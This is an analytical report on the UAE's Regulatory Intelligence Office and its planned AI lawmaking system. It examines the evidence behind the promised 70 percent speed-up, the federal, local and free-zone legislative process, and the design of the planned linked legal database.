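# The UAE Regulatory Intelligence Office: the 70 percent speed claim and the planned legal data system

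## What is the Regulatory Intelligence Office, and what has it been asked to build?

The Regulatory Intelligence Office is a unit of the federal government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its job is to build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that helps officials write laws, track their effects and propose changes to them. The UAE Cabinet created the office on 14 April 2025, at a meeting in Abu Dhabi chaired by Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai. According to the official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the office sits under the General Secretariat of the Cabinet. It leads the system's design and implementation and coordinates the work with federal and local authorities and private companies.

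The General Secretariat is the Cabinet's administrative staff. Article 66 of the Constitution requires the Cabinet to have one (English version: Constitute Project, *United Arab Emirates 1971 (rev. 2009)*, 1971). The project therefore belongs to the executive, and the staff who assist ministers now also run the effort to change how bills are made.

The Cabinet promised that the project would make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. It also promised a single database linking federal and local laws to court judgments, government procedures and public services. The system would track the effects of laws on people and the economy every day, and regularly suggest updates. Sheikh Mohammed added that the system would have links to research centres abroad, so that the UAE could adapt foreign policies and legislative practice to its own circumstances.

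Official English texts call the overall project the "Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem". The Arabic phrase is closer to "legislative intelligence", which is why some English reports call the Regulatory Intelligence Office the "Legislative Intelligence Office".

### How a federal law is made today

The process that the government wants to shorten begins in a ministry and ends with the rulers of the seven emirates.

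A ministry that wants a new law needs permission before it prepares one. At a public session hosted by the Ministry of State for FNC Affairs (2020), the federal legislation expert Ahmed Mohammed Abdullah Al Shehhi said the first condition is the Cabinet's formal approval. The form that ministries fill in, UAE Cabinet's *مذكرة تشريع اتحادي* ("federal legislation memorandum"), matches this account. It lists preliminary approval to prepare a law and the issuing of a law as separate requests. A ministry asking for a law to be issued must attach a copy of the preliminary approval, which can come from the Cabinet or from the Ministerial Development Council, a smaller body of ministers.

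The preparatory work takes place between the two requests. Al Shehhi said a committee of experts, specialists and lawmakers works with local governments to outline the problem. A Technical Committee for Legislations then handles the drafting. It checks whether the proposal fits the country's goals, decides what the law should achieve and how, and works out how far its effects will extend.

The form requires the ministry to explain the present situation and why it calls for a law, identify who the law will affect, and list the related federal laws, local laws and international agreements. The ministry must also estimate the cost in dirhams and describe the economic, social and environmental impact, along with any effect on the country's global competitiveness rankings. It summarises the opinion of every body it consulted and adds its own reply. It submits the complete draft with a table comparing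 current and proposed provisions. Much of this work is searching, comparing and summarising, which AI tools could plausibly take over in part.

Once the Cabinet approves the draft, it sends the bill to the Federal National Council (FNC), an assembly of 40 members. Half are appointed, and the other half are chosen by electoral colleges whose members the rulers of the emirates nominate, according to the Ministry of State for FNC Affairs' *FNC Members*. The FNC discusses the bill and may approve, amend or reject it. This can involve real scrutiny. Before the FNC approved a draft law on cultural heritage in July 2026, one of its committees examined the text through legal, social and economic studies and met representatives of the Ministry of Culture, according to Aletihad's *FNC approves federal draft law on cultural heritage* (2026).

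The FNC's role is advisory, though, and it cannot stop a bill. Under Article 110 of the Constitution, if the FNC rejects a bill or amends it in a way the President or the Federal Supreme Council (made up of the seven rulers) does not accept, either may send it back to the FNC. The President may also promulgate the bill over the FNC's objection once the Supreme Council has approved it. The English text of Article 110 seems to allow this override only after the bill has been sent back and the FNC has refused a second time, but the UAE Government's summary, *Issuing federal laws and decrees*, presents the two as alternatives.

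After the FNC stage, the Cabinet submits the bill to the President, who forwards it to the Supreme Council. If the Supreme Council sanctions it, the President signs and promulgates it. The law must then be published in the Official Gazette within two weeks, and it takes effect one month after publication unless it specifies another date. Article 110 sets no deadline for the earlier steps.

The official descriptions match the Constitution on the later steps, but the early steps do not appear in it. Article 110 starts with the Cabinet preparing a bill and mentions neither a preliminary approval nor a technical committee. The Cabinet also makes its own rules of procedure. So it can presumably reorganise research, consultation and drafting as it likes. But removing the FNC or the Supreme Council from the ordinary route would take a constitutional amendment, which needs the agreement of two thirds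 of the FNC members present.

The Constitution already allows shorter routes. If a law is urgently needed while the Supreme Council is in recess, Article 113 lets the President and the Cabinet issue it as a decree-law, provided that it does not conflict with the Constitution. They must submit it to the Supreme Council within a week. Al Shehhi put the deadline at a week after the Council convenes, but the Constitution and the government's summary both give only a maximum of one week. If the Council approves the decree-law, it has the force of law, and the FNC is only notified at its next meeting. Otherwise it lapses, although the Council may let its past effects stand. Under Article 110, if a law is needed while the FNC is absent, the Cabinet can take the bill straight to the Supreme Council and the President, and the FNC again learns of it afterwards.

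Many of the rules people in the UAE must follow are not laws in this strict sense. The Cabinet issues executive regulations, which fill in a law's details but may not amend or suspend it, and ministers issue decisions and circulars for their sectors. None of these has to go through the FNC. The English word "regulation" in the project's name covers these rules as well as laws, and a percentage gain in "lawmaking" could mean quite different things for a ministerial circular and a company law.

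### Federal, local and free-zone law

The promised single, linked database is harder to build because the UAE has several lawmakers. Article 120 of the Constitution gives the federation sole power to legislate on and administer some subjects, including foreign affairs, defence, federal taxes, education, public health, currency and immigration. Under Article 121, the federation can also legislate on labour relations, real estate, banking, insurance, intellectual property, company law and the main civil, commercial and criminal codes, among other subjects, but it does not have exclusive power to administer them. The emirates have authority over everything else.

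Federal and local legislation can still overlap. Article 149 lets the emirates pass their own laws on the subjects in the second group, but Article 151 gives federal law priority where the two conflict. Emirates also enact local rules to put federal laws into effect. It is therefore normal for two valid texts, one federal and one local, to cover the same subject.

Each emirate also has its own ways of making law. The Government of Ras Al Khaimah's *Law-making process*, for example, describes laws, executive regulations and Emiri decrees, which the ruler or the crown prince acting on the ruler's behalf issues. Judgments come from more than one court system because local judicial authorities hear whatever the Constitution has not assigned to the federal courts.

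Free zones, which have their own business rules, add a further layer. Two of them, the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), are financial free zones that also have their own civil and commercial law and their own courts. Federal law determines how such zones are created and how far they are exempt from federal provisions. The Cabinet's announcement of April 2025 mentioned only federal and local legislation. By January 2026 the plan had grown to include the DIFC and the ADGM, according to *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* by the international law firm Pinsent Masons.

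This explains why the office's mandate refers to partnership with local authorities. The Constitution obliges authorities in the emirates to help the federation supervise how they carry out federal laws, treaties and federal court judgments. This duty may not extend to handing over an emirate's own laws and service data in a form that a federal AI system can use, so the office will probably depend on cooperation.

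### Why the government wants it

The General Secretariat gave its reasons in May 2025, at a briefing for more than 120 leaders from federal and local bodies that deal with legislation or AI. UAE Legislation, the government's legal portal, published an account of the session, *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025). The main complaint was that the number of regulations has grown significantly. Some are redundant and some overlap, and the General Secretariat considers it extremely difficult to monitor them all and keep them up to date. It also said that society, the economy and technology change quickly and that lawmakers tend to react after the event, whereas it wants them to anticipate change.

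These problems are plausible given the division of powers described above, but the published account gives no count or example of redundant or conflicting rules. The UAE Government's *Where to find UAE federal laws* puts the federal collection at more than 1,000 laws and regulations. That figure covers only federal legislation and excludes the judgments, procedures and service data that the new database would also hold.

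The General Secretariat also told the officials that human legislators would remain responsible for approving and issuing regulations.

### Who is building it

The General Secretariat leads the project, working with Presight, a big-data and AI company listed in Abu Dhabi, and the international professional services firm PwC (PricewaterhouseCoopers). Together they produced the main public document on the system, a white paper titled *The UAE: Shaping the Future of Regulatory Intelligence*, which the government launched in January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Its subtitle describes a move from a fixed rulebook to a system of rules that AI helps keep current.

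Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* lists four authors for the whitepaper: Asma Al Nabouda, director of the Regulatory Intelligence Office; Xiaodong Zhou, chief technology officer at Presight; Lachlan Roos, a PwC Middle East partner who leads on transformation and AI; and Alex Rosenrauch, who heads PwC Middle East's legal AI work. The outlet also identifies G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, as Presight's majority shareholder.

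Three of the four authors work for companies that stand to gain from the project, so it would be a mistake to read the white paper as a disinterested assessment. The companies have been open about their interest. Presight (2026) announced the launch under a headline that began "In partnership with Presight". PwC Middle East's web page *Designing AI-Enabled Regulation for the Governments of the Future* presents the white paper as a model for governments worldwide and invites readers to learn about NewLaw, a legal service that the firm sells. In the government's release, UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026), the heads of Presight and of PwC's Middle East business both describe the project as a "global benchmark", although nobody outside the project had a working system to compare with others at that point.

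It is less clear how the three divide the work. PwC's Middle East senior partner, Hani Ashkar, called the firm "the strategic partner" and said it was helping to design the system. Presight's chief executive, Thomas Pramotedham, congratulated the government but did not say what the company would supply. The government's release and Presight's share most of their text, and neither contains a price, contract terms or any indication of who writes the software.

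### Progress since April 2025

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 April 2025 | The Cabinet approves the system and creates the office |
| May 2025 | The General Secretariat briefs more than 120 federal and local leaders |
| January 2026 | The government launches the white paper in Davos |
| November 2026 | The Cabinet's secretary-general reports that the system is still in development |
| 2027 | Target for release to government bodies, legislators and legal specialists |

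The November statement came from Maryam bint Ahmed Al Hammadi, minister of state and secretary-general of the Cabinet, in a speech at Dubai Future Week. *مريم الحمادي* (2026), published in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan on 20 November, reported the details. Nineteen months after the Cabinet's decision, the government was still developing the system and aiming for the same 70 percent. It was seeking to make the system available the following year to federal and local government bodies, legislators and legal specialists, but not to the general public.

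Al Hammadi also described a somewhat more ambitious system than the Cabinet had in April 2025. It would use agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself, and would also link public opinion to legislation. Specialists would review the drafts it proposed. The use of agentic AI follows a wider policy, as the government wants a 50 percent shift towards agentic AI in its work within two years.

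The government has announced other AI projects in the meantime. On 2 September 2026 it launched an AI adviser to speed up Cabinet decisions, according to Al Amir's Gulf News article *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (2026). On 25 November, five days after the Al Bayan article, the Cabinet approved the FedAI platform as part of a plan to use AI across government services, according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). As of early December 2026, Al Hammadi's speech remained the latest public statement on when the office's own system would reach its users.

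## What does the 70 percent claim mean, and what supports it?

The 70 percent figure is a target, and the government appears to have published no evidence for it. Searches in English and of Arabic news up to early December 2026 found no baseline (how long lawmaking takes without the system), no method of calculation and no pilot result. It is also unclear what would become 70 percent faster.

### The official wording

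In its English account of the April 2025 Cabinet meeting, Dubai Media Office reported that the system would speed up the legislative process "by up to 70 percent". It said AI tools would reduce the time and effort of research, drafting, evaluation and enactment. Enactment means the formal steps that turn a draft into law, so the claim covers more than preparing the text.

The government's Arabic statement, which the financial news site Argaam published the same day, made a slightly weaker claim. In that version, the system would *enable* officials to use AI to speed up the "cycle of issuing legislation" by up to 70 percent, and the sentence did not list the four stages. The government also called the system a "new baseline" for legislative work, but it used the phrase figuratively and gave no measurement.

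In May 2025 the General Secretariat of the Cabinet listed shortening the legislative cycle "from months to weeks" among the opportunities it expected from the system, according to UAE Legislation, but it gave no percentage. It also described a cycle that runs from the first idea for a regulation to the measurement of its effects after it takes force. Nobody can get from the first idea for a law to measuring its effects within weeks, so the General Secretariat presumably meant only the part of the cycle that ends when the law is issued.

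The government's January 2026 release on the white paper contained no speed figure. In Davos that week, Al Hammadi spoke of "faster, higher-quality" legislation, also without a figure, according to UAE Cabinet's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026). The figure reappeared in her November 2026 speech. Al Bayan reported that the system, still in development, *aims* to speed up the cycle of issuing legislation by up to 70 percent.

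### How press reports changed the claim

"Up to 70 percent" is a maximum. The claim would still be true if one simple amendment went through 70 percent faster and every other law went through 10 percent faster.

Several outlets dropped the words "up to" from the 70 percent claim. The Financial Times' *UAE set to use AI to write laws in world first* (2025) reported that the government expected AI to speed up lawmaking by 70 percent, citing the Cabinet's summary of the meeting. The Star's *AI will soon help draft laws in this Middle Eastern country* (2025), a story from the news agency AFP, gave 70 percent as the stated aim. ProPakistani's *UAE Will Use AI to Write its Laws* (2025) attributed the 70 percent figure to Sheikh Mohammed. The official account quotes him promising a "faster and more precise" process, but his quoted remarks contain no percentage.

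The Express Tribune's *UAE becomes first country to use AI to write laws* (2025) kept "up to" in its text, but its subheading described a system expected to "automate 70% of lawmaking". That differs from a claim about speed, because a ministry could automate 70 percent of its tasks and still wait months for the other 30 percent.

### The 50 percent cost saving

The Express Tribune also reported that officials expected a 50 percent cut in the cost of lawmaking, based on "internal projections" that it did not identify. None of the official statements above contains a cost figure.

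The 50 percent figure probably comes from older and broader claims about AI. When the UAE launched its national AI strategy in October 2017, the government suggested that AI could bring governments "50% potential savings" through less paperwork and simpler transactions (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *His Highness Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid launches UAE Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, 2017). In April 2025, Malay Mail (2025), drawing on a report in The Telegraph, mentioned a UAE estimate that AI in general could raise the country's gross domestic product (GDP) by 35 percent and halve government costs. The Express Tribune applied both numbers to the lawmaking project. A system for drafting and monitoring laws could hardly enlarge the economy by a third, so the newspaper seems to have mistaken general AI forecasts for forecasts about this project.

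Some saving is still plausible. Vincent Straub, a researcher at Oxford University, told the Financial Times that governments often pay law firms to review legislation, but he did not estimate the saving.

A second 70 percent figure, which appeared in the same month, is easy to confuse with the speed claim. Al Khawaldeh (2025), in *UAE to become first country to utilise AI in writing laws*, reported a forecast by the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence that AI could cut the Dubai government's overheads by 70 percent. That forecast is about one emirate's running costs, not how fast the federation makes laws.

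### Two ways to read "70 percent faster"

The claim could mean that making a law would take 70 percent less time, so a law that used to take ten months would take three.

The claim could also mean that the rate of lawmaking rises by 70 percent. An office that used to finish ten laws a year would finish 17. If it works on the same number of laws at once, each law takes 1/1.7 of the original time, or about 59 percent. A law that used to take ten months would take about 5.9, a cut of only 41 percent.

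| Time before AI | If duration falls by 70 percent | If the rate rises by 70 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 3 months | 5.9 months |
| 3 months (13 weeks) | 3.9 weeks | 7.6 weeks |

The word "accelerate" fits a 70 percent higher speed, which would reduce the time needed to 59 percent of the original. "From months to weeks" describes a large fall in duration, which weakly favours the first reading, a 70 percent cut in time. The evidence is weak because a three-month process would end in weeks on either reading, while a ten-month process would still take three months after a 70 percent cut. To finish the ten-month process in eight weeks, the government would have to cut the time by about 82 percent.

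Because the promise is to reduce "time and effort", the figure could also refer partly to staff hours. For example, an official might need two working days to write an opinion on a draft law but take three weeks to send it because of other duties. An AI tool that cut the writing to half a day would save 75 percent of the effort, but the reply would arrive only a day and a half sooner. The government could therefore meet a 70 percent target for staff work while businesses and residents noticed little change in how long laws take.

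### Why faster drafting is not enough

If the target refers to calendar time, AI can only save time on the steps it affects. Take the whole process as 1, and let *f* be the fraction of the time spent on steps that AI speeds up. If those steps become *s* times faster, they now take *f*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The saving is therefore:

**total saving = *f*(1 − 1/*s*)**

Computer scientists call this relation Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

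In an invented example, a law takes ten months, with four for research and drafting and six for consultation, review and approval, so *f* is 0.4. If AI makes research and drafting five times faster, the saving is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent, and the law takes 6.8 months. If AI makes them instantaneous, the saving is 40 percent and the law takes six months. That is still slightly longer than the 5.9 months required by the weaker reading of the target.

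Even if drafting were instantaneous, the government would have to cut the other steps from six months to three to reach a three-month total. If drafting became five times faster, those steps would have to shrink to 2.2 months.

The same formula gives the speed-up that a 70 percent cut requires:

| Share of the time that AI affects | Speed-up needed on that share |
|---|---|
| 60 percent | Impossible: the most it can save is 60 percent |
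| 70 percent | Instantaneous |
| 80 percent | 8 times faster |
| 90 percent | 4.5 times faster |
| 100 percent | 3.3 times faster |

The formula assumes that the steps follow one another, but a ministry may consult other bodies while it is still drafting, in which case faster drafting saves less time. The formula also leaves out any work that AI adds. Straub warned in April 2025 that AI models "continue to hallucinate", or make things up. Models have improved a great deal since, but specialists are still supposed to review the system's drafts. If checking added two weeks to the invented example, the time saved by instant drafting would fall from 40 to 35 percent.

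The value of *f* in the UAE is not public, and it must vary with the type of rule. A ministerial circular may consist almost entirely of research, drafting and internal review, so a 70 percent cut is achievable if AI makes each of those several times faster. The same cut is much harder to achieve for a federal law, which must pass through the FNC and then the Supreme Council.

### Which other steps could the UAE shorten?

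Consultation inside government is one stage that AI could speed up. It could send each ministry or emirate only the clauses that affect it, and summarise the replies within minutes. But people still have to decide what they think of a proposal, and a shorter deadline gives them less time. That time matters in the UAE because local authorities often have to apply federal laws, and may be the first to see that a rule will not work in their emirate.

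Companies and other members of the public can also review draft federal laws and decisions on the government's legislation platform, according to the UAE Government. AI could sort their comments quickly. If the government also shortened the comment period, it would probably lose the more careful responses first, because companies need time to work out what a new rule would cost them.

The FNC's review is harder to speed up from outside because the Constitution sets no deadline for it. Better briefing material could help its committees work faster, but they also question ministries, and how long that takes depends on how many questions members have. The government could avoid the wait by using more emergency decree-laws. That would save a good deal of time without any AI, but it would skip the only stage at which an assembly outside the executive examines the text.

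The time spent on approval by the Cabinet, the President and the Supreme Council may be the easiest to cut. Much of that time is presumably spent waiting for a meeting or a signature. More frequent decisions would shorten the wait without removing any scrutiny, though this saving too would come more from scheduling than from AI.

Some supporters see less debate as an advantage. Hesham Elrafei, a solicitor who drafts laws in the UAE, described the new approach as a move away from systems built on political compromise and contrasted it with parliaments where laws "get stuck in endless political debates", Malay Mail reported. The comparison is a weak argument for the 70 percent figure because the FNC cannot block a bill, so the UAE has less parliamentary delay to remove than the countries he had in mind. His argument also treats debate only as lost time, although debate is one way lawmakers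 find mistakes.

### What a test would need

No one can check the claim until the government publishes a baseline, and recent years would make a poor one. By April 2025 the UAE had updated more than 80 percent of its federal laws within four years, according to the Arabic statement that Argaam published. By January 2026 Al Hammadi put the share at 90 percent. Officials were therefore already updating an unusually high volume of laws before the system existed. If the baseline came from the years before this campaign, the system could get credit for improvements that people had already made. And if future work consists mostly of small amendments to recently updated laws, the average time will fall even without AI.

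The test would also need fixed start and end points. Measurement could start with a ministry's first idea, the Cabinet's preliminary approval or the first draft. It could end when the Cabinet approves the text, when the Official Gazette publishes it or when it takes effect. A government that measured only from preliminary approval to first draft might well find a 70 percent cut, while the whole process, as the public experiences it, would shorten by much less.

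The types and number of laws matter for the same reason. The FNC approved only seven federal bills in the session that had ended by August 2026, according to Al Bayan's *«الوطني»يعتمد 7 مشاريع قوانين اتحادية* (2026). With so few bills, one difficult one can distort the average. If six bills took six months each and the seventh took two years, the average would be 8.6 months, although the typical bill took six. Cabinet regulations would provide more cases. At the April 2025 meeting alone, the Cabinet approved changes to two regulations on space activities and several decisions under the corporate tax law. But these measures do not go through the FNC, so officials should report them separately.

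A comparison group would help separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes. If the release planned for 2027 reached some ministries a year before others, researchers could compare similar laws from both groups over the same period. Ministries should not choose which laws to put through the system, because they might pick the easy ones.

Finally, a test has to measure quality, because a law that takes three months but needs correcting twice in its first year saves little time. Officials could count both the corrective amendments made within two years and the conflicts with other laws found only after publication.

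There is little sign that such a test has begun. The Star said in May 2025 that "initial tests" of AI in drafting and revising legal texts were under way, but named no source and gave no details. According to UAE Legislation, the white paper includes a procedure called the "Regulatory Intelligence Innovation Loop" for proposing, evaluating and piloting new uses of AI, but the government's release on the paper reported no results from this procedure.

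### Evidence from other AI projects

Other governments use AI for parts of the same work. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn’t Necessarily a Terrible Idea* describes the UAE plan as part of a wider trend of legislatures using AI for research, drafting, translation and data processing. The US state of Virginia is piloting an AI agent that scans its statutes, regulations and guidance for contradictions and redundant rules, according to the consultancy Deloitte. The UAE system is also meant to review existing law. Neither source reports how long the work took before and after AI was introduced. Malay Mail noted that Brazil had tested AI in drafting a single law, but one law cannot show a typical saving.

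The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence has published measured gains from 15 government uses of AI. The examples in Al Khawaldeh's article include a 300 percent increase in the recovery of lost items and an 85 percent improvement in the accuracy of property valuations. They suggest that government bodies in the UAE can put AI to practical use, but none of these examples measures time or involves lawmaking. They make it more believable that AI can help with research, drafting and review, but they don't support a figure as high as 70 percent for the whole process.

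### Coherence before speed

One principle in the government's white paper is that "legislative coherence and clarity" take priority over "faster law", according to Pinsent Masons. In her November speech, Al Hammadi argued that a law should be judged by its effect on people's quality of life. For example, she said that when an AI agent processes and issues a trade licence, the applicant should get a quicker decision, but also fair treatment, a way to find out who is responsible and the chance to object if the decision is wrong or biased.

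This can fit with a speed target. Checking a draft against every related law takes people a long time, and a system that did it well could make lawmaking faster and laws more consistent. The wording "up to" also leaves officials free to take longer over a difficult law.

Of these aims, the government has put a number only on speed, not on reducing contradictions or making texts clearer. An official who has to choose between meeting a deadline and doing another round of checks therefore has an incentive to meet the deadline. PwC Middle East, which helped write the white paper, promotes "faster policy cycles" alongside clearer regulation. Marie Chowdhry, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons in Dubai, expects rules to change more often under the new system. Businesses would have to read and adapt to each change, however coherent it was.

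## What would the legal database contain, and how much of its design is public?

The system needs existing rules in one place so it can check a draft against them. The government has been fairly open about what the integrated legal database should hold, but it has published very little about how the system would store, link or test its contents.

Official texts use different names for the system. In April 2025 the Cabinet promised the "largest national legislative database", according to Dubai Media Office's English account. A month later the General Secretariat described a "smart legislative map" based on an integrated database, according to UAE Legislation. Presumably the database would store legal texts and the map would record how they connect.

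### The planned contents

The Cabinet promised in April 2025 to include federal laws, which should be the easiest part because most are already online. According to the UAE Government, the UAE Legislation portal covers all federal legislation since the country's formation, in Arabic and English, with executive regulations and a chronological list of updates. The Ministry of Justice runs a second bilingual portal. The remaining work is to convert these web pages into data that software can use.

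The same promise covered local laws, which are more scattered. The UAE Government describes the federal portal as "associated with all local legislative platforms" but doesn't explain the association, which could mean shared data or just web links. The emirates also have their own legislative bodies, such as Dubai's Supreme Legislation Committee. Its secretary-general, Ahmed Saeed bin Meshar, told the newspaper Emarat Al Youm in November 2026 that the committee works with government departments to make sure they apply legislation correctly.

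The white paper added the DIFC and the ADGM to the plan. The database would hold their case law as well as their legislation and regulation, according to Pinsent Masons. Federal legislation treats financial free zones like these separately from other free zones, as the definitions in one decree-law published on UAE Legislation show. It is unclear whether the database would also include the ordinary free zones' own rules.

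The April 2025 announcement also promised that the database would include court judgments. A searchable collection of judgments seems to exist already, because in July 2026 Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president of the UAE, launched an AI platform for the courts. It retrieves and compares precedents, gives access to legislation and helps draft judicial documents, according to LexisNexis' *UAE launch of world first fully integrated AI powered judicial platform* (2026). The two projects overlap, but there is no public sign that they will share data.

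The same April 2025 list also included government procedures and services. A procedure is the steps that officials follow, and a service is what a resident or company applies for, such as a visa. Legislation already sets some of the details, including many fees, but the forms and working steps are more likely to be in each ministry's own systems. The last item on the list was "field-level systems", which the Cabinet did not define but which may mean the software that inspectors or border officials use. In May 2025 the General Secretariat added that the planned system would connect directly to government databases, so the plan involves live data as well as documents.

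The Cabinet promised to monitor foreign legislation in real time and assess what matters to the UAE, but it did not promise to store foreign laws in the database. One obvious source is a platform that the Gulf Cooperation Council launched in June 2026, with more than 24,000 documents on the legislation its member states share, Emarat Al Youm reported. The General Secretariat already studies foreign practice by ordinary means. It worked with the World Economic Forum and Boston Consulting Group on a paper that discusses cases including the Brazilian and Indian instant-payment systems, according to the World Economic Forum's *White papers* page.

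The latest addition is public opinion, which Al Hammadi mentioned in a speech in November 2026. Al Bayan's report of the speech does not explain where the public's views would come from. Comments that people submit on draft laws would be the simplest source, since each one concerns a known text. Social media posts would be much harder to use, because someone complaining about a parking fine rarely cites the legal article behind the fine.

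### What linking requires

Putting all this material in one database would make it searchable. Linking the material takes more work. The official texts do not describe how the office plans to do this, but any system that does it needs at least four things.

The database would need a stable identifier for every provision. In April 2025 the front page of the UAE Cabinet's legislation site listed 15 titles, and only one included the instrument's own number. One entry was a Cabinet decision amending another Cabinet decision, which contains the executive regulations of the federal law on medically assisted reproduction. A lawyer can work out that chain from the title, but software needs a fixed code for each text, article and paragraph that stays the same even if the law's name or article numbers change.

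The system also needs dated versions of laws. UAE Legislation's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) gives that office the job of proposing data protection policy. In June 2026 the government moved the office's functions to a new authority, so a search that found only the 2021 text would send people to the wrong body. Some references also change their target while their wording stays the same. For example, the decree-law that defines free zones refers to a 2004 law "as amended, or any law superseding it".

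Each link in the database needs a type, such as "amends", "implements", "interprets" or "applied by a service". Without types, an official could see that two texts were related but not whether one had replaced the other or merely cited it. Types also reduce the number of comparisons software must make. A thousand laws make 499,500 possible pairs, so software that compared every pair and raised one false alarm per thousand comparisons would produce about 500 false alarms. Comparing only texts that bear on the same provision would produce fewer.

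Finally, the database has to match each Arabic provision with its English counterpart. Otherwise, someone who asks a question in English may get a translation of an outdated version. Differences in wording can matter in court. UAE courts give precedence to the Arabic when the two versions of a contract differ, according to Presight, which has worked on a legal translation model for federal prosecutors.

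### An invented example

Suppose that a federal law allows people to sell food they cook at home if they have a permit. The database might hold these four records:

| Record | Content | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law, Article 12 | The ministry must decide within 30 days of an application | None needed |
| Cabinet resolution, Article 4 | The 30 days start when the kitchen passes inspection | Implements Article 12 |
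| Court ruling | The 30 days start when the applicant files the form | Interprets Article 12 |
| Online permit service | The timer starts after the inspection | Applies Article 4 |

None of these looks wrong on its own, but if software follows the links back to Article 12, it finds two different starting points for the same deadline. If an inspection takes three weeks, an applicant could wait 51 days for a decision while the ministry's records show that the service met its deadline.

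The software can find the mismatch, but an official has to decide which rule is better. Executive regulations may not amend a law, so the ministry might correct the resolution and reset the timer. It could also decide that inspections need more time and propose a change to Article 12.

A gap would show up as a missing link. If the legislature extended Article 12 to food trucks and the resolution still covered only home kitchens, a search for provisions without implementing rules would find the new paragraph. The search would also produce false alarms, because many provisions work without further rules.

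Dates also matter here, because if a later amendment to Article 12 stated that the period starts after the inspection, the court's ruling would apply only to the earlier version. This problem is likely to be common in the UAE, because many older judgments probably interpret wording that changed in the recent overhaul of federal legislation.

Adding local law could reveal a problem that doesn't appear in the federal texts. If one emirate allowed its inspectors 45 days to visit a kitchen, the ministry could not wait for the visit and still meet the court's 30-day deadline in that emirate.

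### The Unified Regulatory Digital Twin

In engineering, a "digital twin" is a virtual copy of a physical thing, such as a jet engine, that is kept current with data from the original. The white paper applies the idea to law. Pinsent Masons quotes its description of the Unified Regulatory Digital Twin as a "real-time, virtual mirror" of the whole regulatory system, including how the law operates. In the food example, the twin would contain both the text of Article 12 and data from the permit service. According to the government's summary on UAE Legislation, the twin would also include links to enforcement and to the courts' application of the law.

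Users could ask the twin questions in plain language. According to Pinsent Masons, the government expects it to identify the laws relevant to a scenario, or to explain how existing laws might interact with a planned one. For example, someone could ask which rules apply to selling cakes from a flat in Sharjah, and a ministry could ask what a proposed food-safety law would change for those sellers. A useful answer would need to cite the exact provisions and their dates so that the reader could check it. The public accounts do not specify whether answers would include these citations.

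The system would also use AI to draft legislation for review, within parameters that humans set. Under the white paper's "Sovereign Governance-in-the-Loop" framework, people would decide at every critical point "from data to decision", but the public accounts do not list those points. In the food example, one could be when an official accepts that the conflict is real, and another when a legislator approves new wording. An earlier choice, such as which judgments to load, could affect the answer just as much.

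Marie Chowdhry of Pinsent Masons thinks the framework in the white paper implies audit trails, kill switches and different powers for different roles. The government's summary lists none of these controls.

The white paper also includes a glossary to give legislators and software developers a common vocabulary. This is useful because a link marked "suspends" would be misleading if some of the people entering data thought it meant "repeals". But a glossary does not specify how a computer should store the links.

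### Obstacles to integration

The DIFC and ADGM courts follow the common-law tradition, in which earlier decisions are a source of law, while courts elsewhere in the UAE follow the civil-law tradition, which starts from written codes. An "interprets" link may be enough for most civil-law rulings, but for common-law cases the database would also need to record whether a later court followed a decision, overruled it or found that its facts were different.

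Including both traditions also creates false conflicts. A DIFC contract rule can lawfully differ from the federal civil code, because federal law exempts financial free zones from some federal provisions. Software would have to check where each rule applies before comparing the two.

Including unpublished judgments would give officials a fuller picture of how courts apply a law, but a company affected by a resulting amendment might be unable to check the rulings behind it. The official texts state that the database will include "judicial rulings" but don't specify which courts or years, or whether unpublished rulings count.

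The hardest obstacle may be getting data from separate authorities. An emirate that publishes all its laws could still have good reasons not to share its permit office's live records. Data rules also differ. The DIFC and ADGM free zones each have their own data protection commissioner and do not apply the federal data protection law, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). Mondaq's *Smart legislation with human oversight*, a legal commentary on the project, recommends harmonising federal and free-zone rules.

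The builders know that fragmented regulation is a problem in the region. PwC's *Revolutionising regulation*, which sets out an earlier idea for a digital compliance platform, lists "regulatory fragmentation across diverse jurisdictions" among the Middle East's difficulties. Common software can make fragmentation easier to manage, but an emirate could still withhold its data.

### Does the new AI and data authority have a role?

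The government announced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority on 14 June 2026. The authority has no announced role in the project, although its functions overlap with what the database needs. It combines the federal AI office, the digital government arm of the telecommunications regulator and the Emirates Data Office. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs it, and its tasks include aligning federal and local digital projects, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*.

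The authority will also oversee the integration of government data platforms, set standards for them and monitor whether federal bodies comply, according to *UAE establishes new federal authority for AI and data*, an analysis by the law firm Al Tamimi & Company. It could therefore decide how a ministry must format the service data that the Regulatory Intelligence Office wants. But the firm cautioned that the authority's formal powers were still unclear, as was how it would work with regulators in the emirates and free zones. Neither this analysis nor Morgan Lewis's mentions the Regulatory Intelligence Office.

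### What the government has and has not disclosed

The table below is based on the official announcements, the government's summary of the white paper and Pinsent Masons' account. The full white paper, which Presight announced as a free download, may contain more detail.

| Subject | Stated | Not stated |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | The system will use agentic AI | Which models, and who supplies them |
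| Data format | Machine-readable, bilingual and interoperable | Technical standard and type of identifier |
| Hosting | A "secure data structure" that complies with UAE data protection laws | Location and operator of the servers |
| Training data | Nothing | Whether the project trains its own models, and on which texts |
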